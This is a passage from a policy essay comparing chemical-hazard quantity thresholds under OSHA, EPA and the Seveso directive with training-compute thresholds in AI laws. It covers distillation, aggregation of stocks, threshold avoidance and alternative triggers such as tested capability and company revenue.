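The US figures below come from OSHA's *Process Safety Management and Risk Management Plan Regulatory Requirements*, and the EU figures from the directive's first annex.

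| Substance | OSHA | EPA | EU lower tier | EU upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia (anhydrous) | 10,000 lb (4.5 t) | 10,000 lb (4.5 t) | 50 t | 200 t |
| Chlorine | 1,500 lb (0.68 t) | 2,500 lb (1.1 t) | 10 t | 25 t |
| Phosgene | 100 lb (0.05 t) | 500 lb (0.23 t) | 0.3 t | 0.75 t |
| Methyl isocyanate | 250 lb (0.11 t) | 10,000 lb (4.5 t) | None | 0.15 t |
| Methyl chloride | 15,000 lb (6.8 t) | 10,000 lb (4.5 t) | No separate entry | No separate entry |

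OSHA's threshold is usually lower than EPA's, probably in part because workers stand closer to a leak than neighbours do, but for methyl chloride it is higher. The EU lets a site hold almost nine times as much chlorine as EPA does before its rules apply. For methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, EPA's threshold is about 30 times the EU's. These differences suggest that each threshold is a policy judgement, since a substance doesn't become dangerous at one particular amount.

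Thousands of sites exceed the thresholds. EPA counted 12,542 in February 2015, including 3,667 distributors of farm chemicals and 1,923 government sites that use chlorine and other chemicals for treatment. *Lower tier sites* (Wood, 2023) lists 6,526 lower-tier and 4,870 upper-tier sites in the EU as of October 2023.

Once a process holds more than the threshold quantity of a substance, EPA sets its duties by criteria other than quantity. EPA's *Applicability of Program Levels* explains that a process gets the lightest duties if a worst-case release would not reach any place where the public gathers and no release has caused serious harm off site in the past five years. A remote process with many times the threshold quantity of refrigerated ammonia may qualify. A company can therefore reduce its duties by holding less of a substance or by making a release less likely to hurt anyone off site.

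### Adding up divided stocks

Regulators use aggregation rules, which add divided amounts together, to stop companies from avoiding a threshold by splitting one large tank into several small ones. OSHA treats vessels as a single process if they are connected or close enough together that one release could involve them all. Chlorine often comes in 150-pound cylinders. Ten of them in one room reach OSHA's threshold of 1,500 pounds, and 17 exceed EPA's threshold of 2,500. EPA also forbids companies to divide a connected process into sections to get lighter duties for some of them, and the whole process must meet the strictest level that applies to any section.

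The US rules generally compare each toxic substance with its own threshold. A process with 2,400 pounds of chlorine and 9,900 pounds of ammonia is just below both of EPA's thresholds, so the Risk Management Program doesn't apply to it. The Seveso rules also add different substances together. If a site holds an amount *qᵢ* of each substance and the threshold for that substance is *Qᵢ*, the directive covers the site when

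$$\sum_i \frac{q_i}{Q_i} \ge 1$$

Suppose a site has 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia. Each amount is below its lower-tier threshold, but together they give

$$\frac{6}{10} + \frac{25}{50} = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1$$

so the directive covers the site. With the upper-tier thresholds the sum is 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.365, so the site belongs in the lower tier. Operators calculate separate sums for dangers to health, fire and explosion, and dangers to the environment. Chlorine and ammonia count together here because both are toxic to inhale.

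The two systems also differ in which stocks they add together. Seveso counts everything on land that one operator controls, apart from very small, isolated amounts, so moving a tank to the far end of the site rarely brings the total below the threshold. Under the US rules it can, if the move puts the tank out of reach of a release from the other vessels. Neither system adds up the stocks of two distant sites, even if the same company owns both. A law with a training-compute threshold raises the same question of which amounts to add together.

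### The general duty below the thresholds

US sites below the thresholds still have legal duties under two clauses that set no minimum quantity. The Clean Air Act's general duty clause, as EHS Daily Advisor summarises it, requires operators to know the chemical hazards at their site, keep the site safe and limit the consequences of any accident. A clause in workplace law requires employers to protect staff from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them.

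The general duty closes much of the legal gap but leaves oversight weaker at small sites. A site below EPA's threshold files no risk management plan, so inspectors may not know what it holds. The general duty also lets the operator decide what counts as safe, whereas the detailed rules specify studies, audits and training. Trade standards can supply some of that detail. For example, the ammonia refrigeration industry has written codes for systems too small to fall under those federal rules.

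### Stocks kept just below the limit

Desrosiers (2018), in *Managing Risks Under Legal Thresholds*, reports that facilities commonly use controls to keep their chemical stocks below legal thresholds, some by "fractions of a percent". Others rely on an exemption for flammable liquids in tanks at atmospheric pressure. The source is a practitioner's conference abstract that gives no count of sites, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is.

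The practice is legal, and the trade press explains how to do it. EHS Daily Advisor suggests using less of the substance, shrinking a tank, or moving a tank away from another process. A company that can't do any of these may be able to write a limit into a state permit, but regulators can enforce the limit only if the company keeps records, such as daily logs of the tank's contents. A permit limit preserves some oversight because the site must keep showing that it stays under the limit.

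Many sites have left EPA's programme, according to its records. EPA requires a site to deregister within six months if its only covered process falls below the threshold. SAFTENG's *Interesting look at some RMP Data*, an undated summary of EPA figures, gives about 1,000 deregistrations and 250 new registrations for chlorine. The figures are about 1,300 and 800 for ammonia, and about 175 and 25 for sulphur dioxide. Water works disinfect water with chlorine and often remove the leftover chlorine with sulphur dioxide, so the large falls in registrations for both chemicals could mean that many works have changed their methods.

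The totals don't show why the sites left. EPA's *Risk Management Program De-registration Form* (2013) lists three specific reasons, which are that the site reduced its stock below the thresholds, stopped using regulated substances or closed, and it has a box for other reasons. Even a full count of the answers would not show whether sites had cut their use of chemicals or moved them elsewhere, because a plant that halved its use of chlorine would tick the same box as one that moved half its chlorine to a nearby site. Some sites stop updating their plans, and the Congressional Research Service (2020) found that EPA cannot tell from its data which of them closed, broke the rules or reduced their stock without telling the agency.

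Thresholds can also make a problem look smaller than it is. Massachusetts requires companies to report toxic releases only if they make or use more than a set amount of a chemical. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40% of the apparent fall in the state's toxic releases may have come from companies that no longer had to report. Those companies may have cut their use of a chemical to below the threshold but still released some of it. Similarly, if misuse moved from hosted models to local ones, a frontier developer's count of banned accounts could fall while total misuse stayed the same.

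### Air-quality rules and smaller plants

The most careful measurements of a shift towards smaller producers come from studies of air pollution rules. *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries* (Becker and Henderson, 1997) uses US census records of individual plants from 1963 to 1992. A revised version appeared in 2000 as *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*.

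Since 1978, the EPA has classified counties each year by whether their air meets national standards. In a county that failed the ozone standard, a new polluting plant had to install the cleanest equipment in existence, whatever the cost. In a county that met the standard, a large new plant could negotiate over equipment and cost, and a small one faced no equipment rule at all. Inspectors also concentrated on large plants. They visited 27% of metal-container plants between 1985 and 1992 but only 2.4% of plastics plants, which were much smaller on average. Becker and Henderson learned from interviews in Rhode Island that regulators often didn't know certain small plants existed.

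The study covers four industries: industrial organic chemicals, metal containers, plastics and wood furniture. Becker and Henderson compared each county with itself over time, because counties often have dirty air as a result of being good places for industry, which would make a comparison between dirty and clean counties misleading. When the stricter rules began to apply, the number of new plants fell by 26% to 45%, depending on the industry. The fall was largest in organic chemicals, which had the biggest plants. In most of the industries, it began about five years earlier for plants owned by multi-plant companies than for single-plant firms, which were typically a tenth of the size.

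Smaller firms opened a larger share of new plants as a result, most clearly in metal containers. Multi-plant companies opened about 106 container plants between 1967 and 1972 but only about 45 between 1987 and 1992, while single-plant firms opened about 71 in the first period and 72 in the second. This part of the evidence is weaker because much else changed between the two periods. Becker and Henderson call reading causes into such trends "more an exercise in persuasion" than hard evidence. In organic chemicals, the shift didn't last. New single-plant firms multiplied around 1980, but many soon closed, and multi-plant companies had almost the same share of plants in 1992 as in 1972.

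The rules mostly changed which firms opened plants and where. Existing companies did not generally shrink their plants to escape the rules. In three of the four industries, new plants were larger in the strictly regulated counties, apparently because owners preferred to negotiate once and build everything at the start. A similar effect in AI would be new developers of small models gaining customers, rather than frontier developers deliberately training smaller models.

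For the argument about AI, this is good evidence that strict rules for large producers can move activity to small ones that regulators watch less closely. Becker and Henderson conclude that the shift to small new plants and the exemptions for old plants made pollution worse than it would otherwise have been. But they also describe the regulation as generally very successful at reducing many kinds of emissions, so this is not evidence that the rules backfired overall. Some of the displaced plants also moved to places where their pollution reached fewer people.

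### Real reductions and divided stocks

When a site drops below a threshold, the danger may have been removed, reduced or moved elsewhere. A water treatment plant that replaces chlorine gas with bleach or ultraviolet light removes the risk of a large toxic cloud from a chlorine tank. This is inherent safety in Kletz's sense, although some of the hazard may move to the factory that makes the bleach. Other responses satisfy EPA's rule but leave most or all of the chlorine in existence. The table compares the options for a factory that starts with 4,000 pounds of chlorine in one process.

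| Response | Total chlorine gas | Most that one release could involve | Above EPA's threshold? | At or above OSHA's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4,000 lb | 4,000 lb | Yes | Yes |
| Switch to bleach | 0 lb | 0 lb | No | No |
| Hold less and reorder more often | 2,400 lb | 2,400 lb | No | Yes |
| Separate the stock into two distant processes on the site | 4,000 lb | 2,000 lb | No | Yes |
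| Move half the stock to another site | 4,000 lb | 2,000 lb | No | Yes |

EPA's form has a separate box for a site that stops using regulated substances, but it records the last three responses in the same way. The lower OSHA threshold still covers all three, which is an advantage of having two rules with different limits. Dividing the stock halves the worst single release, but it also creates a second place where an accident can happen, and smaller stocks can mean more deliveries by road.

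A regulator that wanted to reward only real reductions would need to know what happened to the substance, not just how much remained at the original site. It could ask the operator of a site leaving regulation whether they had changed the process, cut production, or moved the stock, and to which address. Similarly, if use of frontier models for a dangerous task falls after a restriction, that is a real reduction only if people stopped attempting the task rather than switching to another model.

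### Accidents at sites below the thresholds

If threshold avoidance makes accidents more likely, sites below the thresholds should have a poor record, and a Polish study suggests that they do. *Major Accident Hazard Posed by Non-Seveso Establishments in Poland* (Gajek and Michalik, 2013) reports an accident index about 2.5 times higher for hazardous sites outside the Seveso rules than for sites within them. It also presents computer simulations of what releases at sites outside the rules could do.

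This ratio is hard to interpret. Small sites are easy to miss, and if the count leaves some out, the accident rate looks too high. Non-Seveso sites are also a mixed category. *Zakłady niesevesowskie* (Gajek, 2024) proposes a definition that includes both sites with less than the threshold quantity of a listed substance and sites with other substances that could cause a major accident. A high rate in the second group would be a reason to extend the list, but it would not be evidence about whether the thresholds are too high.

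The EU's own accident records point the other way, at least among sites that the directive covers. According to the European Commission's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017), countries reported 421 major accidents between 2000 and 2014, and around 70% of them happened at upper-tier sites. Upper-tier sites make up about 43% of the total. If the lower tier accounted for all the remaining accidents, an upper-tier site had about three times as many as a lower-tier one:

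$$\frac{0.70/0.43}{0.30/0.57} \approx 3.1$$

Sites with larger stocks therefore have more major accidents on average, despite stricter rules, but the pattern varies by industry. In Wood's figures, lower-tier sites had 74% of the major accidents in power supply but 10% of those in general chemicals.

Part of the difference between the tiers comes from the definition of a major accident. One criterion is that the accident involves at least 5% of the upper-tier threshold, which is easier to reach at a site with a large stock. But Castro Rodriguez, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing the Major Industrial Accident Potential Based on Dangerous Substance Criteria* that sites below the lower tier can also meet this criterion. For chlorine, 5% of the upper-tier threshold is 1.25 tonnes, and the directive doesn't cover a site with chlorine alone until it has 10 tonnes. A site with 2 tonnes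 could therefore have a major accident by the EU's definition without ever being subject to the directive.

American data are even less help. EPA requires covered sites to report five years of serious accidents, but EPA's *Accidental releases from non-covered processes* confirms that they must leave out accidents in processes below the threshold. The reports therefore omit the accidents researchers most need to know about, those that happen after a process drops below the threshold. To find out whether avoidance causes accidents, researchers would have to use hospital, fire service or insurance records to follow the same sites before and after they dropped below the threshold. They would also have to compare those sites with similar ones that stayed above it.

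### West Fertilizer

On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people. (A federal agency ruled in 2016 that someone had started the fire deliberately.) The main gap in the rules was that their list of substances left out ammonium nitrate, although people sometimes cite the explosion as an example of a small site that escaped the rules because of its size. The company had told EPA that it stored 54,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, more than five times the threshold, and had filed a risk management plan for it, but the ammonia tanks did not cause the explosion.

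Neither OSHA's nor EPA's list of threshold quantities includes ammonium nitrate, although OSHA's includes two related compounds, ammonium perchlorate and ammonium permanganate. Lowering every threshold to one pound would therefore not have brought West's ammonium nitrate under either rule. Only the general duty and other, more specific rules applied to it. EPA's main estimate of the harm at covered sites, which implies about 59 deaths over ten years, also excludes the West accident. That accident killed about a quarter as many people as all the accidents EPA counted.

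After the disaster, EPA asked in a request for information, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, whether it should add ammonium nitrate to its list. The 2017 rule strengthened other requirements but did not add the chemical. Small biological models pose a similar problem for AI rules, because a rule written only for general-purpose models would miss them at any threshold.

Listing the substance would not have been enough without a suitable threshold. The EU lists ammonium nitrate, but the lower-tier threshold is 1,250 tonnes for fertilizer that passes a detonation-resistance test. If the United States had adopted that threshold, the amount that exploded at West would still have been far below it.

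## AI laws that start at a level of training compute

Several AI laws impose extra duties on developers who use more than a set number of operations to train a model. Most small models fall well below these thresholds, and distillation lets a developer build a more capable model without crossing them. How much this matters depends on what the laws require above the threshold and which operations they count.

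### The thresholds in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of the main thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A 2026 amendment left the threshold unchanged (European Commission, *Article 51*). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

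The Act also has a lighter tier, which includes many small models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers in this tier must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release a model under a genuinely free licence can skip most of the documentation. These duties don't include checking whether the model could help someone carry out an attack.

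California's threshold is ten times the EU's. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses nearly the same definition of covered models and the same revenue threshold. Its original version barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments signed in March 2026 removed that ban (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

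South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also has safety duties that start at 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure the government set by decree. The United States has no federal law with a compute threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP if trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

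The two state laws mostly require developers to publish and report. They don't require developers to refuse requests or check users' identities, so they give people little reason to leave a frontier model. The first premise of the displacement argument, that restrictions make frontier models less useful, applies much more to refusals and withdrawals than to these laws. The EU's power to restrict access could affect users more.

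### What a small model's training adds up to

For an ordinary dense language model, the Commission's guidelines accept a simple estimate of training compute:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 30 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens therefore takes

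$$6 \times (30 \times 10^{9}) \times (36 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is 65% of the EU's threshold and 6.5% of California's. The training set in this example is large but realistic, since the guidelines describe two models with under 2 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. The table applies the same formula to other sizes.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
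|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | No | No | No |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| 30 billion | 36 trillion | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| 200 billion | 36 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer could train the 30-billion-parameter model on about 55 trillion tokens before reaching the EU's threshold, and on about 550 trillion before reaching California's. By this estimate, a small model is unlikely to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP through pre-training alone.

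Some very large models stay below the EU's threshold too. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters but only 40 billion are active, so training it on 36 trillion tokens would take about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Z.ai may have used more or less text, and later training would add to the total. But this estimate suggests that a compute threshold can also miss the kind of large open-weight model that Hugging Face and others turned to in 2026.

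Estimates near the threshold are also imprecise. The Commission accepts a margin of error of 30%, so a developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

Specialised models can fall outside these laws however much compute they were trained with. California's and New York's laws cover only models designed for generality, and the ability to perform a wide range of tasks is a criterion in the EU's guidelines. By the same rough formula, the 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, the DNA model, took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is more than 20 times the revoked order's threshold for biological models, but a model that only returns DNA sequences is probably outside all three current laws.

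### Counting the teacher's compute

A student model gets much of its ability from its teacher, so counting only the student's training understates the compute behind it. Epoch AI, in an essay with writers from Google DeepMind, gives DistilBERT as an early example. It kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took only 3% of the compute used for the teacher.

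There are three reasonable ways to count the training compute. Suppose a developer trains the 30-billion-parameter student on 36 trillion tokens and has a teacher score every token, as Meta did for most of Muse Glimmer's pre-training. Suppose also that the teacher has 100 billion active parameters and was trained on the same amount of text. Scoring takes about two operations per active parameter per token, because the teacher's parameters stay fixed.

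| What the developer counts | Running total (FLOP) | Above the EU's threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Also running the teacher to produce the scores | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Also training the teacher | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The Commission's guidelines rule out the third count, since developers need not include the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. They probably require the second. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, includes synthetic data generation in the total. Under the guidelines, developers should count the compute behind any non-public synthetic data, including samples they discarded. It is unclear from either text whether a teacher's scores for real text count as synthetic data. But the guidelines' general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, as running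 the teacher clearly does.

If that reading is right, distillation from scores is harder to leave out of the EU's compute count than it first appears. With the same student and text, any teacher with more than about 49 billion active parameters would take the total past 10²⁵ FLOP. But developers need not count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, so they can easily leave out the teacher's compute by publishing its output or downloading output that another developer has published.

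Distillation from written answers adds very little to the compute counted under any rule that leaves out the teacher's training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples. If they averaged 10,000 tokens and the teacher had 40 billion active parameters, generating them took about 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the EU's threshold. Even if DeepSeek had discarded nine samples for each one it kept, the total would still be under 0.1%.

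The guidelines treat pruning differently. When a developer builds a model from existing parameters, the compute used to train those parameters counts toward the new model's total. The totals for Mistral's current small models, which it pruned from a larger one, would therefore include the larger model's training compute. The total for a student model that starts from random parameters would not, even if the student were the same size as a pruned model and equally capable.

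It is also unclear when a smaller version counts as a new model. The Commission treats everything a developer does after the first large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so a quantized copy of a frontier model keeps the original's classification. The Commission's guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that blur this boundary. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) takes them to mean that smaller variants count as general-purpose if the original did. That reading is hard to reconcile with the exemption for a parent model's training, at least when the distilled model has its own pre-training run. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

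### New York's deleted distillation clause

New York came closest to writing a distillation rule into law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

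The guidelines assume that one widely used data-centre chip runs at half its maximum rate of 989 trillion operations a second, which allows a rough conversion from compute to cost. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the 30-billion-parameter student costs about $7.3 million to train, so the clause would have covered it. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on the same text costs about $1.9 million and would have fallen outside the clause, as would nearly any model fine-tuned on a teacher's written answers.

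The clause had two other gaps. It defined distillation as training a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, so a developer could have argued that a somewhat weaker student model didn't qualify. The duties also applied only to developers who had already spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A start-up that distilled someone else's frontier model would usually have had no duties, so the clause would mainly have affected small models from companies the law already covered.

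The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the clause. It counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention teacher models or synthetic data. California's definition is almost identical. The table summarises each rule.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Teacher's training | Synthetic data | Status |
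|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Not counted, according to the guidelines | Counted unless publicly accessible | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Not mentioned in the definition | Not mentioned in the definition | In force |
| Original RAISE Act | 10²⁶ and over $100 million | Not added, but some distilled models covered | Not mentioned | Replaced in March 2026 |
| Amended RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Starts 1 January 2027 |
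| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biology | Not counted, according to Epoch AI | Not counted, according to Epoch AI | Revoked in January 2025 |

People who modify a published model are even further below most of these thresholds. Under the EU's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Fine-tuning the 30-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/12,000 of that threshold, so a person who removes a model's refusals will almost never take on these duties. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered fine-tuned versions of the largest models, but only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the California State Assembly.

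### Why lawmakers chose compute, and what it misses

Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training, because they have to reserve the chips. The EU can therefore require notice before a model exists. Epoch AI adds that auditors can check the figure afterwards and compare it between companies. Training compute also reflects both the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. Most university groups and small companies can tell immediately that they are far below the threshold.

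Critics object that compute is a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. Small models regularly outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. One reply is that governments can change the threshold. Hooker suggests thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

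Lawmakers have given regulators ways to update these thresholds, but progress has been slow. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust its threshold when technology makes this necessary, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

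Much of the pressure in the EU is to raise the threshold, which would leave a larger number of capable models below it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, while Bertuzzi's April report expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. A Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Changing the threshold could either reduce the number of models covered or bring in capable models trained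 with less compute, but not both.

Epoch AI goes further and questions which compute matters. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and a version of o1 that OpenAI probably built from it scored 77%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The EU and both states include such training in the total, but it would hardly change the total despite the large gain in score. Software such as Claude Code can also make a model much more capable at work without any more training, so no measure of training compute will reflect that gain.

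The EU's guidelines also exclude the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Developers can use a lot of compute to build reward models, and OpenAI researchers credited theirs for part of a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Epoch AI still doesn't conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. New frontier capabilities will probably continue to appear first in the models that cost the most to train, so a threshold can serve as a first filter for which models to examine, even if it predicts their abilities badly. The EU's threshold works roughly this way, since a developer whose model exceeds it can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

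This is a good defence of thresholds as a way to find new dangers, but it doesn't help with older ones. A small model that can do what a frontier model did a year earlier will fall below the threshold, even though the frontier model was above it. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would cover the 8-billion- and 30-billion-parameter examples above. It would also cover many models with no dangerous ability, and the threshold would have to keep falling as training methods improved.

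### Tested capability and company size

A law could instead apply to any model that passes a test of dangerous ability, however much compute its training took. This is the closest fit to the concern about small models, but the testing would be a burden. If every developer has to test every model to learn whether the law applies, small developers lose the simplicity of a compute threshold. If the regulator runs the tests, it will soon have more models than its staff can handle. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people. If each of them tested one model a week for 46 weeks, they would cover 1,656 models a year, less than a tenth of one percent of the two million on Hugging Face. Most of those are variants or narrow tools, so a regulator would not need to test them all, but it would need some way to choose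 which ones to test.

The EU's rules already depend partly on a model's capabilities. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, number of users, autonomy and tool use. For models that power agents, autonomy or tool use can be decisive, according to a Commission FAQ.

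However, small models rarely fit the standard. A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the guidelines state that this level is not fixed. A small model that trails the frontier by six months or more will therefore usually fall short, even if it can do something that would have alarmed regulators a year earlier. Toner draws the same distinction between targeting the best current models and targeting a fixed ability.

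The Commission can also designate a model because its impact, rather than its ability, equals that of the most advanced models. A small model with many users might qualify, but nobody knows how many people use downloaded copies of a model. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had postponed work on the designation criteria, according to an internal document. The Commission's published guidance does not list any model designated below the threshold.

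Company size is much easier to check. California and New York use revenue only to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties, but a law could use revenue alone. A threshold of $500 million in revenue would cover the small models of Google, Meta and Apple, regardless of their training compute. According to the California State Assembly, legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 while the bill was under discussion to address opponents' concerns, so a wider trigger would probably meet resistance.

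| Trigger | When the developer knows | Which small models it could cover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Few or none at today's thresholds | Abilities gained from a teacher, tools or better methods |
| Tested capability | After training | Any that pass the test | Models nobody tests, and abilities without a good test |
| Company revenue | Before training | Those from large companies | Capable models from start-ups and individuals |

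Revenue also has little to do with danger. A revenue trigger would cover a large company's email sorter but not a start-up's model for writing exploits. Capability is the better criterion for small models, and the other two triggers are more useful for deciding whom to test first.

### Chemical safety rules applied to compute

Chemical regulators combine thresholds with tiers of duties, rules for divided stocks, and a general duty that applies even below the lowest threshold. AI law has versions of only some of these.

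California, New York and the EU come closest to an aggregation rule by adding up successive stages of training, so a developer can't stay below 10²⁶ FLOP by calling the second half of a training run "fine-tuning". However, this total covers only the compute that went into one model's parameters, and distillation lets a developer put most of the compute into a different model, the teacher. Adding the teacher's training compute to every student's total would close this gap but cover too much, because a model with 1 billion parameters that can only sort emails would count as a frontier model if its teacher was one. New York's deleted clause had a $5 million floor to prevent this, just as Seveso exempts very small, isolated stocks.

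A regulator could also borrow the Seveso method of adding fractions. Suppose it set a second threshold of 50 million users, purely as an illustration. A model with 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute and 20 million users would then score

$$\frac{6.5 \times 10^{24}}{10^{25}} + \frac{20}{50} = 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05$$

and come under the law, although it is below both thresholds. This would bring in small models that are in wide use. But the EU adds up chemicals only when they pose the same kind of danger, such as toxicity, and there is no similar reason to think that 10²⁴ FLOP is worth 5 million users. The EU's designation criteria avoid the problem by listing several factors without giving them weights, which leaves more to the Commission's judgement.

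The AI Act's two levels, 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, resemble Seveso's lower and upper tiers, but a lower-tier chemical site must have a policy for preventing major accidents, while the developer of a lower-tier AI model mainly has to document the model and disclose information about it.

The EU's approach to AI closely follows Kletz's idea of inherent safety in one respect. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can avoid the heavier duties by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but not by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission holds that a capable model with good filters still poses systemic risk and needs continuing attention. A small model without dangerous abilities would pass this capability test easily, but one with dangerous abilities should not, even if it reliably refuses harmful requests.

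A general duty for AI would require anyone who releases a model of any size to know its hazards and take reasonable care. Ordinary law already does some of this, since developers can be sued for negligence, and New York's act preserves duties under other laws. The duty would have the same weakness as the one for chemicals, because developers below the thresholds would not have to file anything, and a regulator might first hear of a dangerous small model after someone had misused it.

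The comparison with chemicals is flawed because a tonne of chlorine is as toxic today as it was in 1990, while a given amount of training compute produces a more capable model every year. If a government fixes its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and does nothing else, the most dangerous model that a developer can build just below the threshold will become steadily more dangerous. Compute is also only an input, whereas a chemical threshold measures the hazardous substance itself.

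### Staying below a threshold on purpose

Some chemical sites hold their stocks just under the legal limit, but no public evidence shows that any AI developer has shrunk a model, shortened a training run or switched to distillation to stay under a compute threshold. Developers have good commercial reasons to build small models anyway, so the many models below 10²⁵ FLOP don't suggest that developers are avoiding the threshold.

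Developers in the United States have little incentive to stay below the compute threshold. At the prices assumed earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP of training costs about $112 million. A company that can spend that much is unlikely to accept a worse model to avoid publishing a safety plan, especially when New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is more plausible that developers would stay below the threshold in the EU, where the duties are heavier and 10²⁵ FLOP costs only about $11 million. Even there, tens of models were expected to cross the threshold soon, which suggests that it is not deterring many developers.

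Researchers could look for avoidance by checking whether an unusual number of models fall just below a threshold. If developers ignored the threshold, the number of models between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP should be similar to the number in the next band up, after allowing for the general spread of sizes. A cluster just below 10²⁵ that appeared only after the AI Act passed, and only among developers who sell in Europe, would be good evidence of avoidance. The 30% margin of error would make such a cluster harder to detect. A larger obstacle is that only developers who reach the threshold or expect to must notify the Commission, so it receives the least information about models just below the threshold, which matter most for this test.

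## One large hazard or many small ones

The inequality behind the argument's fifth premise compares average harms. But many supporters of restrictions worry most about a single catastrophe, and an average can obscure that risk. If a restriction replaces a small chance of disaster with many minor harms, total harm could rise even though the worst possible event becomes less bad. Chemical engineers face a similar choice when they decide whether to keep hazardous chemicals in one large store or several small ones.

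### Expected loss and worst-case loss

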